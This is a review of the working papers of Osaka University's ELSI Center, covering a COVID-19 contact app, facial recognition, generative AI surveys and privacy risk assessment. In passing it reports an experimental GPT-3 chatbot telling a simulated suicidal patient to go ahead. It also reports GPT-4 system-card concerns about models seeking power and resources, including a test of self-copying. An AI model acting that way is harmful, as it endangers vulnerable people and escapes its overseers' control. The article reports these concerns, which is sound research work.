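# The ELSI NOTE series and other publications of Osaka University's ELSI Center

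## The center, its working papers and their first subjects, 2020 to 2022

ELSI NOTE is a series of numbered working papers from Osaka University's Research Center on Ethical, Legal and Social Issues (ELSI Center). The university founded the center in April 2020, and the first papers came out the same month. They deal with problems that new technologies can meet or cause outside the laboratory, in subjects ranging from facial recognition to genetically modified crops. Most are available only in Japanese.

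### ELSI and RRI

ELSI stands for the ethical, legal and social issues that a technology raises. Atsuo Kishimoto, in *The ELSI Center: Overview and History So Far*, dates the term to 1990, when the American project to sequence the human genome set up a research program on what the results might do to society. The last letter then stood for "implications". The program received 3% of the budget for outside research, later at least 5%, and its work led towards the US law against genetic discrimination. Nanotechnology and brain research later adopted the model. Europeans used the term ELSA, with the A for "aspects", and in the 2010s their version grew into responsible research and innovation (RRI). RRI is roughly a way of running a project so that a technology's effects on society are considered, with the people affected, during its development.

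According to Kishimoto, people in Japan used the term "ELSI" mainly in the life sciences, sometimes as a synonym for bioethics and sometimes for everything about a project except the technology. Research on ELSI received hardly any funding for a long time.

Kishimoto, who became the center's first director, prefers to consider the E, L and S of ELSI separately. Ethics covers the norms that people ought to rely on, which change slowly and underlie the law. Social attitudes shift quickly. Law sits between the two and lags behind new technology. A company can therefore obey every statute and still face public rejection, or build something that no statute yet covers. Kishimoto's examples of such gaps include the nineteenth-century camera, the drone and non-alcoholic beer. Kishimoto concludes that developers should rely on ethics, because law comes late and opinion is fickle. Kishimoto admits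 that the scheme is rough, and it gives little help where people disagree about the ethics.

### The center

The center's Japanese name means something like "research center for the co-creation of social technology", where "social technology" refers to methods for finding, handling and resolving ELSI. On the center's *About us* page, Shojiro Nishio, then the university's president, argued that governments and companies were investing heavily in new technologies and that researchers had to deal with ELSI from the early stages of their work.

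The center has three divisions. The general research division, under Masaki Fukuda, studies governance and research methods. Kishimoto heads the practical research division, which sets up projects with scientists and companies. The third, under Ekou Yagi, brings citizens' views to industry and government. The ELSI Center's *Annual Report 2024* lists the three heads and 20 other members as of March 2025, when Kishimoto was still director, along with dozens of professors from other departments and guests from outside. They include many lawyers, among them specialists in robots, AI, telecommunications and the constitution, as well as sociologists, ethicists, historians of science, a risk researcher and a musicologist.

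### How the series works

The center describes a note in its annual reports as an introduction to the latest research and practice on ELSI in Japan and abroad, but the format varies more than this suggests. Some notes are literature reviews, while others are interview records, transcripts of round tables or risk assessments. No. 48 is a Japanese translation of a British advisory council's report on quantum technology. Academics from other universities and staff of partner companies have also written notes.

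The annual reports for fiscal 2022 and 2024 contain no sign that the notes are refereed before publication, and some authors warn readers of their notes' limits. Kishimoto (2020) says in No. 3, *Trends and Applications of Biometric Technologies, Continued*, that speed took priority over thorough proofreading. Kishimoto (2022) says in No. 25, *Global Trends in the ELSI of Biometric Technologies*, that the selection was the author's own and far from complete. The notes are best read as working papers, written quickly and well footnoted, whose reliability depends on their author. The center posts them on its website and deposits them in the university's open repository, OUKA, where each gets a permanent identifier.

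Output has roughly doubled since the early years:

| Fiscal year (April to March) | Notes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Nos. 1–8 | 8 |
| 2021 | Nos. 9–16 | 8 |
| 2022 | Nos. 17–25 | 9 |
| 2023 | Nos. 26–38 | 13 |
| 2024 | Nos. 39–54 | 16 |
| 2025, to February 2026 | Nos. 55–67 | 13 |

The ELSI Center's *Annual Report 2022* gives eight papers for that year, but its own list has nine. ELSI NOTE No. 67, on how to study people's values about AI in healthcare, appeared on 28 February 2026, according to the ELSI Center's news page.

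Kishimoto wrote or co-wrote at least 17 of the 67 notes, by far the most of any author. Most of these concern data, biometrics or risk. Yusuke Shikano has at least eight, on subjects from research ethics to philosophical dialogue. Yusuke Nagato, who works on ethics and often on quantum technology, has at least six. Ken Kawamura also has at least six, mostly on molecular robots and dual use.

A smaller series, ELSI VOICE, consists of short booklets that record events or introduce a current topic. The first, published in March 2022, was Tadashi Kobayashi's look back at the 1999 Budapest declaration on science and society. Three more followed in fiscal 2022, all about work with business. They covered location data, the research arm of the online marketplace Mercari, and cooperation between companies and academics in general.

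### The first subjects

Many of the early notes dealt with biology or the brain. Four of the first 16 were on neuroscience, and others covered synthetic biology, citizen science in medicine and the rules for modified crops. No. 1 examined molecular robotics, the attempt to build tiny machines from molecules such as DNA. The center's researchers returned to the subject in No. 17, which used conversations with members of the public to build a model of the issues such robots raise. By then they had moved from identifying issues that experts should worry about to studying the public's own concerns, which is close to what RRI demands.

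In No. 2, Kawamura and Ryuma Shineha introduced the problem of dual use, meaning research that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Kawamura and three co-authors returned to it two years later in No. 19, arguing for an ethics that goes beyond adding up costs and benefits. No. 20 collected earlier cases of smart cities, which use data about residents to run urban services, and gave examples of the issues they raise.

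None of the first 25 titles contains the term AI, and the center's surveys of generative AI began only in 2023. However, two of its early lines of work dealt with software that monitors people.

### No. 4: ten questions about a contact app

On 19 June 2020, Japan's health ministry released COCOA, the COVID-19 Contact-Confirming Application. The app used Bluetooth to record when users' phones came close to each other, and alerted users if someone they had been near later tested positive. Kishimoto and Fumiko Kudo, a think-tank researcher who had joined the center as a guest in May, had by then been writing about the app for seven weeks.

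Kishimoto and Kudo (2020) posted their first version, *10 Perspectives on Contact-Tracing Technology and ELSI, Ver. 0.8*, on 30 April, when almost nothing about the contact-tracing app was public. They still expected a civic group, Code for Japan, to supply it. They wrote as people who would soon have to decide whether to install the app, and asked readers to send comments.

By the second version, on 12 May, Apple and Google had limited their contact-tracing software to one app per country, run by a health authority, and the ministry had taken over. In *10 Perspectives and 3 Recommendations on the Contact-Confirming App and ELSI, Ver. 0.9*, Kishimoto and Kudo (2020) noted that government papers from the first days of May gave different purposes for the app. They thought this mattered because an app that helps officials find contacts has to collect some personal data, while one meant to make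 users more careful should collect as little as possible, since officials don't need to know who the users are. Their first recommendation was that the makers say clearly what the app was for. The second was a privacy impact assessment covering both the app and the government's patient database, to which officials planned to link it. The third was public education about what a "close contact" alert means, along with safeguards against discrimination.

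The third version came out on 18 June, the day before the release. For *10 Perspectives on the Contact-Confirming App and ELSI, Ver. 1.0*, Kishimoto and Kudo (2020) went through the official documents and marked each point in blue if the ministry had dealt with it and in red if it had not. The ten perspectives, with the main results, were these:

1. Confirm the purpose. The ministry put quicker help from public health centers first, while the government's technical specification had put changes in users' own behavior first. Neither said how likely the app was to succeed.
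2. Confirm that use is voluntary. Users could refuse the app or delete it at any time. The authors expected pressure from shops or employers to spread if uptake stalled.
3. Learn what "close contact" means and how accurate the alerts are. The threshold was 15 minutes within one metre. The ministry gave no grounds for it and no error rates, and the app apparently took no account of masks or ventilation.
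4. Understand what the app can and cannot do. No ministry paper explained that a user without an alert might still have the virus, so people could mistake silence for a negative test.
5. Understand how the app uses data. Contact codes changed every ten minutes, stayed on the phone and expired after 14 days. Still, a user who learned the date of a contact could sometimes guess the person.
6. Check that the data are secure. A government panel of experts approved the security plan but wanted checks once the app was running.
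7. Know who can see which data. The ministry apparently planned no sharing with third parties, and a patient needed an official number to report an infection, which kept out hoaxes.
8. Check for provision for people who cannot use the app. There was none, although fewer than one in five people in their seventies owned a smartphone. Nor was there any safeguard against prejudice.
9. Know what to do after an alert. The app would ask about symptoms and direct some users to a clinic. The authors found no estimate of whether testing capacity would cope.
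10. Check that outside experts can review the app. The panel had met twice, but its advice did not bind the ministry, which kept no public record of what it had accepted. The authors found no sign of public consultation or of plans for a review after the epidemic.

Blue slightly outnumbered red. The ministry had done well on the software but badly on the matters surrounding it, especially what would happen after release. The paper acknowledged that ten perspectives were a lot for anyone deciding about a free app, and that many people would sensibly leave the judgment to experts, as they do with medicines. It therefore asked the makers to guarantee at least the tenth perspective.

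The English translation, *10 perspectives on COVID-19 Contact-Confirming Application (COCOA)* (Kishimoto and Kudo, October 2020), contains only the questions and a short summary of the results. Readers who do not know Japanese therefore get a useful checklist but miss most of the criticism.

Uptake of the app was disappointing. Ishii (2020), in *Tracing Apps, Privacy, and Protection of Personal Information*, reported about 5.31 million downloads by 3 July, or some 4% of the population. Press reports had spoken of a 60% target, which was unrealistic because only about 65% of people had a smartphone. Komori (2021) still described adoption as apparently low. In Komori's survey of 1,000 people in the Tokyo area, use of the app was associated with what people knew about it, what they thought others expected of them, and how they saw its risks, benefits and costs. Kishimoto and Kudo had wanted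 the ministry to explain several of these things. Mitomo, in *Why Can the COVID-19 Contact-Confirming Application Not Show an Effect?*, assumed that the app had shown no effect and looked for reasons in how such apps spread and how people use them. Mitomo also described the app's purpose as changing users' behavior, a purpose the ministry had played down.

In February 2021 the ministry disclosed the app's worst failure, a technical fault that had kept the Android version from alerting its users since the previous September. It retired the app in November 2022. Kishimoto and Kudo had not predicted a bug, but they had asked whether anyone would regularly test that the app was working, for example every two weeks. They found no answer in the official papers, and no plan for what the ministry would do if the app worked badly. Testing every two weeks might well have caught the fault, which lasted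 four months, in October. Privacy had dominated the public debate and most of the ministry's preparation, but it did not cause the app's failure.

### Nos. 3 and 25: two surveys of biometrics

Biometric technologies recognize people by their bodies or behavior, such as their face, fingerprints or gait. Both notes continue *Current Trends in Biometrics* (2019), a report by the research service of the National Diet Library, Japan's parliamentary library. No. 3 covers October 2018 to March 2020 in 51 pages, and No. 25 covers April 2020 to November 2022 in 74 pages. Both mainly summarize news and official documents on facial recognition, with a link for nearly every item.

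In No. 3, Kishimoto began by asking where developers get the faces. Early researchers paid volunteers to pose and got only a few hundred people. Later ones took pictures from the internet. In January 2019 IBM released a set of a million faces drawn from the photo-sharing site Flickr. It said that owners could withdraw their pictures, but they had no easy way to find out whether their pictures were in the set. A professor in Colorado, using American defense and intelligence money, had photographed more than 1,700 people on campus with a long-range camera and without their knowledge. The company Clearview AI had collected over three billion photographs from websites for a search tool it sold to the police.

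The rest of No. 3 goes country by country and deals mostly with Britain and the United States. Researchers from the University of Essex watched six of the London police's ten trials of live facial recognition and thought it highly possible that a court would find the trials unlawful. In Sweden, the regulator fined a school 200,000 kronor for using the technology to take attendance in a three-week trial with 22 pupils, because it did not accept their consent as valid. In the United States, large technology companies had started to call for regulation, which Kishimoto read as an attempt to head off stricter laws. The paper ends with less than three pages on Japan, covering airport gates and the police's storage of fingerprints and DNA.

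Kishimoto reversed this order in No. 25, which starts with Japan. By 2022 facial recognition had spread from airports into everyday life, and Japanese companies had tried or introduced it in vending machines, hotels, buses, ticket gates, a baseball stadium and a group of Tokyo bookshops that wanted to stop shoplifters. In March 2020 police across the country had begun comparing images from security cameras and social media with photographs of people they had arrested before. The evidence for this spread is limited in one respect, because most of the entries repeat a company's announcement of a trial and few report how the trial went. At least six involve the electronics company NEC, with which the center had begun joint research on facial recognition in July 2022.

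The main change abroad was that regulators had started to act on what journalists had uncovered. Both notes discuss the photo-storage app Ever. No. 3 cites a May 2019 news story that the company had trained facial recognition on its users' pictures without telling them and sold the result to other businesses. No. 25 covers the company's settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, which in 2021 made it delete the photographs of users who had closed their accounts, as well as the models and algorithms it had built from users' faces. Deleting the models and algorithms went beyond an ordinary privacy penalty because the company lost its product as well as the data.

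Legislation made less progress. Members of the US Congress proposed a moratorium on federal use in 2020 and proposed it again in 2021 after the bill lapsed. The Department of Homeland Security withdrew a plan to collect biometric data from immigrant children under 14 after a change of president and about 5,000 public comments, most of which opposed the plan.

No. 25 also has separate chapters on Scotland, Canada, and Australia and New Zealand, and shorter entries on countries such as Brazil, Ukraine and Afghanistan. It has no concluding chapter. Kishimoto recorded events by date and left readers to work out what Japan, where facial recognition was by then common, should learn from them.

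## The two surveys of generative AI in 2023

In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, the center published its first survey of generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content from a user's request. *An Overview of the Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues (ELSI) of Generative AI* (Katirai, Ide and Kishimoto, 2023), No. 26 in the series, has 37 pages and covers news, research and company documents up to the end of March. A second survey, No. 30, followed in September and concentrated on government policy.

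### What No. 26 covers

According to the ELSI Center's 2023 survey work, generative AI makes new content from what people made before, so it can repeat their errors, prejudices and stereotypes. The work also points out that a model cannot draw on anything that nobody has digitized, so whole traditions of writing and art may be missing from its output.

Earlier work on the ELSI of AI, as the authors describe it, asked three questions:

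1. Did the developers collect and process the training data properly?
2. Is the algorithm accurate and fair?
3. Are the system's outputs, and the ways people use them, appropriate?

The authors keep these questions but think generative AI also raises issues of its own. Because it can be used for almost any purpose, they want researchers to study its short-term and long-term effects on each sector of society.

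Most of the note deals first with image generators, such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and then with text generators, such as ChatGPT. Both parts use the same seven headings. These are some of the examples:

| Heading | Image generators | Text generators |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Stable Diffusion had no content filter, and people used it to make pornography | Kenyan workers labeled abusive text for OpenAI for less than $2 an hour |
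| Copyright | Developers trained models on artists' work without asking | A US ruling in favor of Google Books might help developers, unless a model's output competes with the original |
| Bias | Western art is usually the default style | About 93% of the text in GPT-3's training data was English |
| Privacy and security | Models can reproduce pictures from their training data, perhaps including medical images | A fault in March 2023 showed some ChatGPT users other people's names, addresses and partial card details |
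| Information environment | The founder of the investigative outlet Bellingcat made fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest | Google's and Microsoft's chatbots had begun to cite each other |
| Natural environment | Developing the first version of Stable Diffusion emitted about 15 tonnes of carbon dioxide | Training GPT-3 emitted about 552 tonnes |
| Risks of advanced AI | Artists may lose work | OpenAI alone decides what the public learns about GPT-4 |

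The note groups its material under headings but does not estimate which problems are most likely or most serious, so it falls short of a risk assessment. For an overall view of text generators, it relies on a 2021 classification by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which has six categories of harm, and on OpenAI's list of 12 safety problems with GPT-4.

The next chapter covers seven sectors: education, marketing, academic publishing, journalism, entertainment, justice and medicine. Academic publishing and medicine get the most space. Publishers had quickly agreed that a chatbot cannot be an author, because it cannot take responsibility for the work, but disagreed about using one as a tool. The *Nature* journals allowed researchers to use chatbots if they said so in the paper, while *Science* banned AI-generated text unless an editor explicitly permitted it, and treated violations as research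 misconduct.

The evidence from medicine was mixed. Doctors asked ChatGPT 25 questions about preventing heart disease and judged 21 of the answers appropriate. In another trial, an experimental chatbot built on the older GPT-3 told a simulated patient who asked about suicide to go ahead. The survey also describes a dispute in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Two doctors had recommended ChatGPT for drafting discharge summaries, and the journal's editors pointed out that the sample summary contained information nobody had given the chatbot.

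Entries on the other sectors are mostly brief reports of companies trying the technology. The news site CNET published AI-written financial articles under the name "CNET Money Staff" and later found mistakes in more than half of them. Netflix released a short Japanese animation with AI-generated backgrounds, crediting the background designer as "AI (+Human)". The Japanese illustration site pixiv let users filter out AI works and gave them a separate ranking.

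A short last chapter describes the actions of regulators and campaigners, nearly all from March 2023. The European Parliament was still debating the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and had not decided whether systems like ChatGPT would count as high-risk. The US Copyright Office told applicants to disclose any AI-generated content in a work they wanted to register. An American nonprofit asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate OpenAI and stop further commercial releases. Britain preferred flexible rules that would help its AI companies, and planned a code of practice on copyright by the summer.

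Italy took the strongest action. On 31 March its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, citing a recent data leak, the lack of an apparent legal basis for collecting so much training data, and the absence of any age check. ChatGPT went offline in Italy, and OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done to address these problems or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual sales.

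### Copyright in training data

The note's discussion of copyright, one of its most detailed, begins with the training data. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion pairs of images and captions that a German nonprofit had gathered from the open internet. Independent analysts traced almost half of a sample of 12 million images to 100 websites, most often Pinterest. The collection therefore included a great deal of copyrighted work, and Stable Diffusion could imitate the styles of living artists.

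The note then reports an accusation of "data laundering". A nonprofit research body collects the copyrighted pictures a company wants, since American law on "fair use" is more generous to research, and the company then builds a commercial product on the dataset without paying anyone. According to the note, Stable Diffusion came about this way, and its maker, Stability AI, had given money to the nonprofit.

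The authors also consider the counterargument that human artists take from earlier work too. They reply that a human can name the artists who inspired a picture and current AI cannot, and they suggest that developers work on ways to credit and pay artists. They also cite the American legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who argued in 2021 that the law should allow training on any work, copyrighted or not, because wider access to data makes algorithms better, safer and fairer.

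Japan had largely settled the matter in 2018. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act allows people to use a work if their purpose is not to enjoy the ideas or feelings expressed in it. One permitted purpose is "information analysis", defined as extracting elements such as language, sounds or images from a large number of works to compare or classify them. As the survey notes, this covers machine learning.

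However, they leave out the proviso in Article 30-4, which removes the exception if a use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. Much of the later debate in Japan about training data has concerned that proviso. They also do not connect Article 30-4 with data laundering. A company gains from using a nonprofit as a go-between only where the law favors research over business. Article 30-4 makes no such distinction, so doing so would achieve little in Japan.

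The note also fails to connect two related passages. Its discussion of copyright repeats a statement from Stable Diffusion's website that the model learns from principles and that its output never directly copies any single work. Four pages later, its discussion of privacy reports research by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showing that such models memorize some training images and can reproduce them. If Carlini and colleagues were right, the statement was false, and the artists had a stronger case.

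The account ends with two lawsuits. In January 2023 a group of artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art-sharing site DeviantArt in California. The picture agency Getty Images also sued over millions of its photographs, and some of Stable Diffusion's output carried a version of Getty's watermark.

Neither suit has produced a general answer so far. In the artists' case, the judge found the first complaint "defective in many respects" in October 2023, according to Center for Art Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Artists' Intellectual Property*. The artists amended it, and in 2024 the judge let their main copyright claims proceed. Getty sued in both Britain and the United States. It dropped its British claim about training because, according to Creative Bloq's *Is the Getty vs Stability AI ruling the final blow to artists?*, Stability AI argued that the training had not happened in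 Britain. The High Court dismissed the other copyright claims in November 2025, while the American case was still pending. The Conversation's *Two AI copyright cases, two very different outcomes* (2025) contrasts the British ruling with a Munich ruling from the same month, in which a music rights society won against OpenAI over song lyrics in ChatGPT.

### How reliable No. 26 is

The introduction to No. 26 warns that the note is a snapshot and that the situation will probably look quite different a week, a month or a year later. The situation soon changed. Mercari's *National Policy Trends on ChatGPT and Other LLMs and Generative AI* (2023) reports that OpenAI satisfied the Italian authority and restored ChatGPT on 28 April, 16 days after No. 26 came out.

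The note has 137 footnotes, most of which lead to news stories, company websites or preprints (papers posted before peer review). It does not explain how its authors searched for sources or why they chose one over another. The evidence is also uneven. The note says that many people considered the imitation of living artists unethical, but it cites a single Twitter post.

Some of the details are wrong:

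- According to the note, Getty sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt. The source it cites, Gleave and Powell (2023), in *AI and Art*, names only Stability AI, as does AI Law Wiki's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. The authors seem to have mixed up Getty's suit with the artists' suit, which they describe correctly in the entry just above.
- The note repeats a report that Getty wanted $2 trillion in damages. This figure does come from Gleave and Powell, who add an exclamation mark. A later press report, quoted on a copyright blog by Currier, puts the claim at $1.7 billion, or $150,000 for each of 11,383 works.
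- The note dates a poll about Stanford students' use of ChatGPT to January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT existed. The correct year is 2023.
- The note gives 2022 as the date of the report on the chatbot and the simulated patient. The web address in its own footnote shows October 2020, so the result was two and a half years old and said little about the systems of 2023.
- Two footnotes lead to the wrong place. One, for a claim about the environmental costs of language models, goes to a newspaper story about email scams. The other, for an experiment on office workers, goes to an article about the energy use of search engines.

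Other entries are correct, including the date, court and defendants in the artists' suit and the comment that fair use matters more in the American Getty case than in the British one. Mercari gives the same date for the Italian order and two of the same three grounds, but lists inaccurate processing of personal data instead of the leak.

The errors look like the result of haste, and none changes the general picture, but they make the note an unreliable source for specific figures or dates. It works better as an index, since nearly every entry has a link and a reader can check most of them in a minute or two.

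### Loss of control and extreme risk

Under the seventh heading, "risks arising from advanced AI systems", the entries on image generators discuss whether AI art is a democratic advance or a threat to artists' jobs. They also mention a Japanese group's 2016 manifesto about art that AI might make for itself. The entries on text generators raise doubts about whether a private company should be able to keep the workings of such an influential technology secret, and mention a US senator who believed that ChatGPT had taught itself chemistry. None of the entries is about AI escaping human control or causing a catastrophe.

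Loss of control comes up in two other places. One is a two-page box that summarizes OpenAI's "system card" for GPT-4, a document about the model's safety problems. One of the box's 12 items is a sentence on "risky emergent behaviors", which says that powerful models may become able to make long-term plans, act on them, and seek power and resources. Other short entries mention that GPT-4 could make information about weapons easier to get, and that competition between developers could lower safety standards. The box omits the system card's description of a test by outside researchers of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources.

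The last chapter also covers the open letter of 29 March from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. The letter called on all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories argued that even the developers could not understand, predict or reliably control what they were building.

In both cases the note was reporting someone else's concern. Most of it is about harms that had already happened or that researchers had measured, which is reasonable for a record of recent events. But a policymaker who relied on No. 26 in 2023 would have got little help in deciding how seriously to take the letter.

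### No. 30: policy from April to August 2023

*Overview of Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues (ELSI) in Generative AI* (Kishimoto, Katirai and Ide, 2023), the second survey, came out as No. 30 in early September. It has 67 pages and covers April to August 2023. Its stated focus is global policy trends, which had taken up the last few pages of the first survey, No. 26. Kishimoto, the third author of No. 26, is the first author of No. 30.

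In those five months, Europe's national data protection authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT (13 April, after the Italian order), and the European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act (14 June). The European Commission had proposed the law in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so members of parliament had to add rules for generative AI. The EU-Japan Centre for Industrial Cooperation's *Progress and Outlook of the EU's AI Regulation* (2023) noted in August that two years and three months had passed since the proposal.

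Japan chaired the G7 group of rich democracies that year. At their Hiroshima summit in May, the leaders agreed to start the "Hiroshima AI Process", a working group on generative AI. They also acknowledged that member countries might pursue trustworthy AI by different means. A week later the AI Strategy Council, the Japanese government's new advisory panel, published its first paper, *Provisional Summary of Issues on AI* (2023). The council's eight members included computer scientists, a lawyer and several company heads. The paper has a section on how well generative AI suits Japan, placed before the one on risks, and calls for Japan to lead in making international rules. In June the government's intellectual property plan put creators' rights and AI training back on the agenda, five years after Article 30-4 had seemed to deal with them.

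Much of this has since become law. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, settled the question No. 26 had left open by giving general-purpose models duties separate from those for high-risk systems. An amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). In May 2025, Japan passed its first general law on AI, which promotes research and use and contains no fines.

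### The 2024 article on image generators

*Situating the Social Issues of Image Generation Models in the Model Life Cycle* (Katirai, Garcia and colleagues, 2023) reworks the part of No. 26 on image generators for an international audience. The three people who wrote No. 26 worked on it with two computer scientists at Osaka University, Noa Garcia and Yuta Nakashima. It appeared online in November 2023, and the journal *AI and Ethics* published it in 2024. The paper is in English and, unlike No. 26, describes its method. The researchers searched by hand, followed references from the main papers to others, stopped when new papers added little, and grouped the issues into themes.

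The second survey keeps six of the seven headings, shortening "privacy and security" to "privacy". It replaces the seventh, on advanced AI, with "impact on the cultural environment". This suits the material better, because No. 26's discussion of image generators under the old heading was mostly about art. The new heading also covers how inaccurate pictures of historical events might change people's view of the past.

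The main addition is a description of how developers build an image generator and how people use it, in four phases:

1. **Data acquisition.** Developers collect images and captions and filter them.
2. **Model design.** They choose a type of model, train it and perhaps refine it with human feedback.
3. **Deployment.** Users type requests on some platform and get images back.
4. **Use of the images.** People publish the results, which developers may later collect as training data for the next model.

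The survey then identifies the phases in which each of the seven issues arises. Bias, for example, enters with the data, and training builds it into the model. Human feedback can strengthen it, and it spreads when people publish the images. Damage to the natural environment occurs in every phase. The survey turns this analysis into an empty grid, with phases down the side and issues along the top, for others to fill in when they assess a particular model. No. 26 had nothing a developer could use in this way.

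The article is also better on how remedies can backfire. When OpenAI removed sexual images from the training data for DALL-E 2, the model produced fewer pictures of women for neutral requests. "Machine unlearning", which makes a model forget particular data, can help with copyright and privacy but may worsen the portrayal of minorities. Another example is ArtStation, a site that had encouraged artists to describe their pictures in detail to help disabled users. Those descriptions gave developers ready-made captions for training.

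Katirai, Garcia and colleagues conclude that image generators pose risks at least as serious as those of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and that researchers have neglected them. They make a decent case on some points, since people tend to believe pictures more readily than text, and a copied image is easier to recognize than a copied style of writing. But the comparison rests on their reading of the literature, without any measure of how often or how badly either technology harms people. They themselves think that language models may do more damage to the environment.

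The article is less careful about copyright than the note. It says that developers in the United States may use published works for training, but the courts had not decided this, and the artists' lawsuit was partly about that question. However, it correctly describes Getty's lawsuit, without naming Midjourney or DeviantArt as defendants.

Unlike No. 26, the paper ends with recommendations. It asks developers to test models for bias and environmental cost as well as image quality, and to open models and datasets to outside auditors. It also calls for regulation that covers all seven issues, on the grounds that "soft" ethics led by researchers has its limits. This criticism also applies to the center's own work, which consists largely of researchers advising developers.

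## Studies of particular AI and data systems, 2023 to 2026

After the two surveys of generative AI, more of the center's notes dealt with a single system, and several offered a procedure that other organizations could copy. The center also continued to publish surveys in the *ELSI NOTE* series, including a literature review on quantum technology (No. 41), one on cybersecurity (No. 51), and a preliminary study of blockchain (No. 54).

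### Privacy impact assessment

Most of the procedures build on privacy impact assessment, a review in which an organization works out how a planned use of personal data could harm the people concerned. Kishimoto and Kudo had called for such a review of the COVID-19 app in 2020. *Risk Management for Personal Data Utilization (1)* (Kishimoto, 2024), No. 39 in the series, describes how five countries, the European Union and the international standards bodies approach these assessments.

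Kishimoto argues for the method because new uses of data appear too quickly for anyone to sort them into legal and illegal, or safe and dangerous. Japan's privacy law refers to "improper" acts as well as illegal ones, so somebody has to judge the unclear cases.

| Place | First rule or guide | Who it covers | How assessors judge the risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2002 | Federal agencies | Checklist |
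| Canada | 2002 | Federal agencies | Standard scales for areas of risk |
| New Zealand | 2002 | Mainly public bodies | Privacy principles, often with a grid of up to 5×5 |
| Australia | 2006 | Federal agencies | Check against 13 privacy principles |
| Britain | 2007 | Central government; since 2018, any high-risk use of personal data | 3×3 grid |
| European Union | 2018 | Public bodies and companies, for high-risk uses | No fixed method |
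| International standard | 2008; current standard first issued in 2017 | Any organization that chooses to follow it | 4×4 grid, as an example |

The grids plot likelihood against impact. In the international standard, the lowest level of impact is the annoyance of retyping something, while the highest includes debts a person can never repay, lasting illness and death. The standard illustrates likelihood with the theft of paper documents, which is practically impossible from a room with a badge reader and an access code but very easy from a lobby.

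The guides all stress that an assessment is a process, and most recommend starting it early enough to change the project. They also recommend more work for bigger risks, but give less help with rating them. Kishimoto points out that in engineering, people usually know what they want to protect and can measure the danger. With personal data, the ratings are bound to be subjective, and the important part is listing the risks. Kishimoto writes that the aim is less to estimate risk accurately than to show concretely, inside the organization and to the public, that the organization considers the use safe.

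This is honest, but an organization that has already decided to go ahead has a strong incentive to give low scores, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it scored fairly.

Japanese public bodies make a similar assessment for files that contain the national identity number. The assessment is voluntary for companies, although the privacy regulator has encouraged it since 2021. Kishimoto also thinks "privacy" is too narrow a heading for AI, whose risks include false information and threats to democracy. He suggests that "risk assessment" may be a better name.

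### No. 43: face recognition at the university's doors

Two months later the center published its own assessment, of the NEC face-recognition locks that Osaka University had installed at 27 places on its campuses. The system was the largest of its kind at any Japanese university. Staff were tired of lost and demagnetized cards and handwritten key registers. Use was voluntary, and the old cards still worked.

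Kishimoto, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Assessment of a University-Wide Digital Transformation Measure at Osaka University*, explain how the face-recognition locks work. Users upload a photograph, which goes to a university server and to NEC's cloud. A camera at the door extracts numerical features from the person's face, compares them with those of the stored photograph, and opens the door if the match is close enough. The university planned to delete the pictures taken at the door after about two weeks.

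University research on people may need approval from an ethics committee, but teaching and administration do not, so no committee had to look at the locks. According to Kishimoto's slides for a March 2025 workshop, the center found out about them from a press release in December 2023 and contacted the office in charge. That office then asked for an assessment. About ten people worked on it from January to March 2024, with backgrounds ranging from ethics and economics to pharmacy. They took these steps:

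1. **Decide whether to do an assessment.** The system was new to the university, used people's faces and affected many visitors, so the group chose a full one.
2. **Set the limits.** The group assessed only the 27 entrances. It left out library loans and class attendance, for which the university was considering face recognition later, and cybersecurity, which the university handled separately.
3. **List the people affected.** Besides students and staff, these included children at the campus nursery, canteen workers, contractors, neighbors and hospital patients.
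4. **Identify the risks.** Members wrote down 57 risks, each with the people it would affect and what those people would want to protect. The group then merged them into 13. (The counts in the note's own table add up to 58.)
5. **Rate each risk.** The group scored impact and likelihood from 1 to 4, assuming the worst case it could reasonably imagine, and multiplied the two.
6. **Choose measures.** The group asked the office what it had already done and drew up a list of 12 measures.
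7. **Rate what remains.** The group scored every risk again as if the university had taken all 12 measures.

A score of 8 or more meant that the university had to act. From 3 to 6 it should act as far as possible, and at 1 or 2 it could leave the risk alone. For privacy and human rights, the group used these scales:

| Level | Impact (mental distress) | Likelihood (share of people) |
|---|---|---|
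| 4 | Damage beyond recovery | 50% or more |
| 3 | Damage that needs treatment | 10% or more |
| 2 | Temporary damage | 1% or more |
| 1 | Slight discomfort | Less than 1% |

More than a third of the original entries were classed as poor communication. For example, people might think that the university was watching them or that they no longer had any other way to get in. Another risk was that consent would not be free, because staff in a department that promotes the system may feel they have to register. The group rated this risk high and proposed a briefing before the launch and a ban on using registration or usage rates as performance targets for departments. With these measures, the score fell to 6 or less. Kishimoto and colleagues attribute the large drop to the briefing, which is odd, since a briefing does little about pressure from a superior and the ban on targets looks more useful.

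Before any measures, four of the 13 risks required action, eight fell in the middle band, and action on one was optional. After the measures, none scored above 6, and the group concluded that the university could accept all the risks the system posed.

Because the scores are multiplied, irreparable harm to just under 1% of people scores 4, the same as slight discomfort for more than half of them, although 1% of a large university is hundreds of people. The group also gave a high rating to the risk of introducing the system without listening to those affected, but the note mentions no students or visitors among the raters.

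It is not clear how much the university changed, because Kishimoto and colleagues do not report which of the 12 measures were new or which the university later adopted. The lower scores assume, among other things, talks with users before the launch, but the note is dated 5 June 2024 and the trial began that month. The university did hold an online briefing, where the center presented the assessment. The assessment may have had a more lasting effect on later projects. The office and the center have met every two weeks since then, and according to the ELSI Center's annual report, the center listed the risks of the university's digital identity cards and reviewed the terms of use before the cards launched in January 2025.

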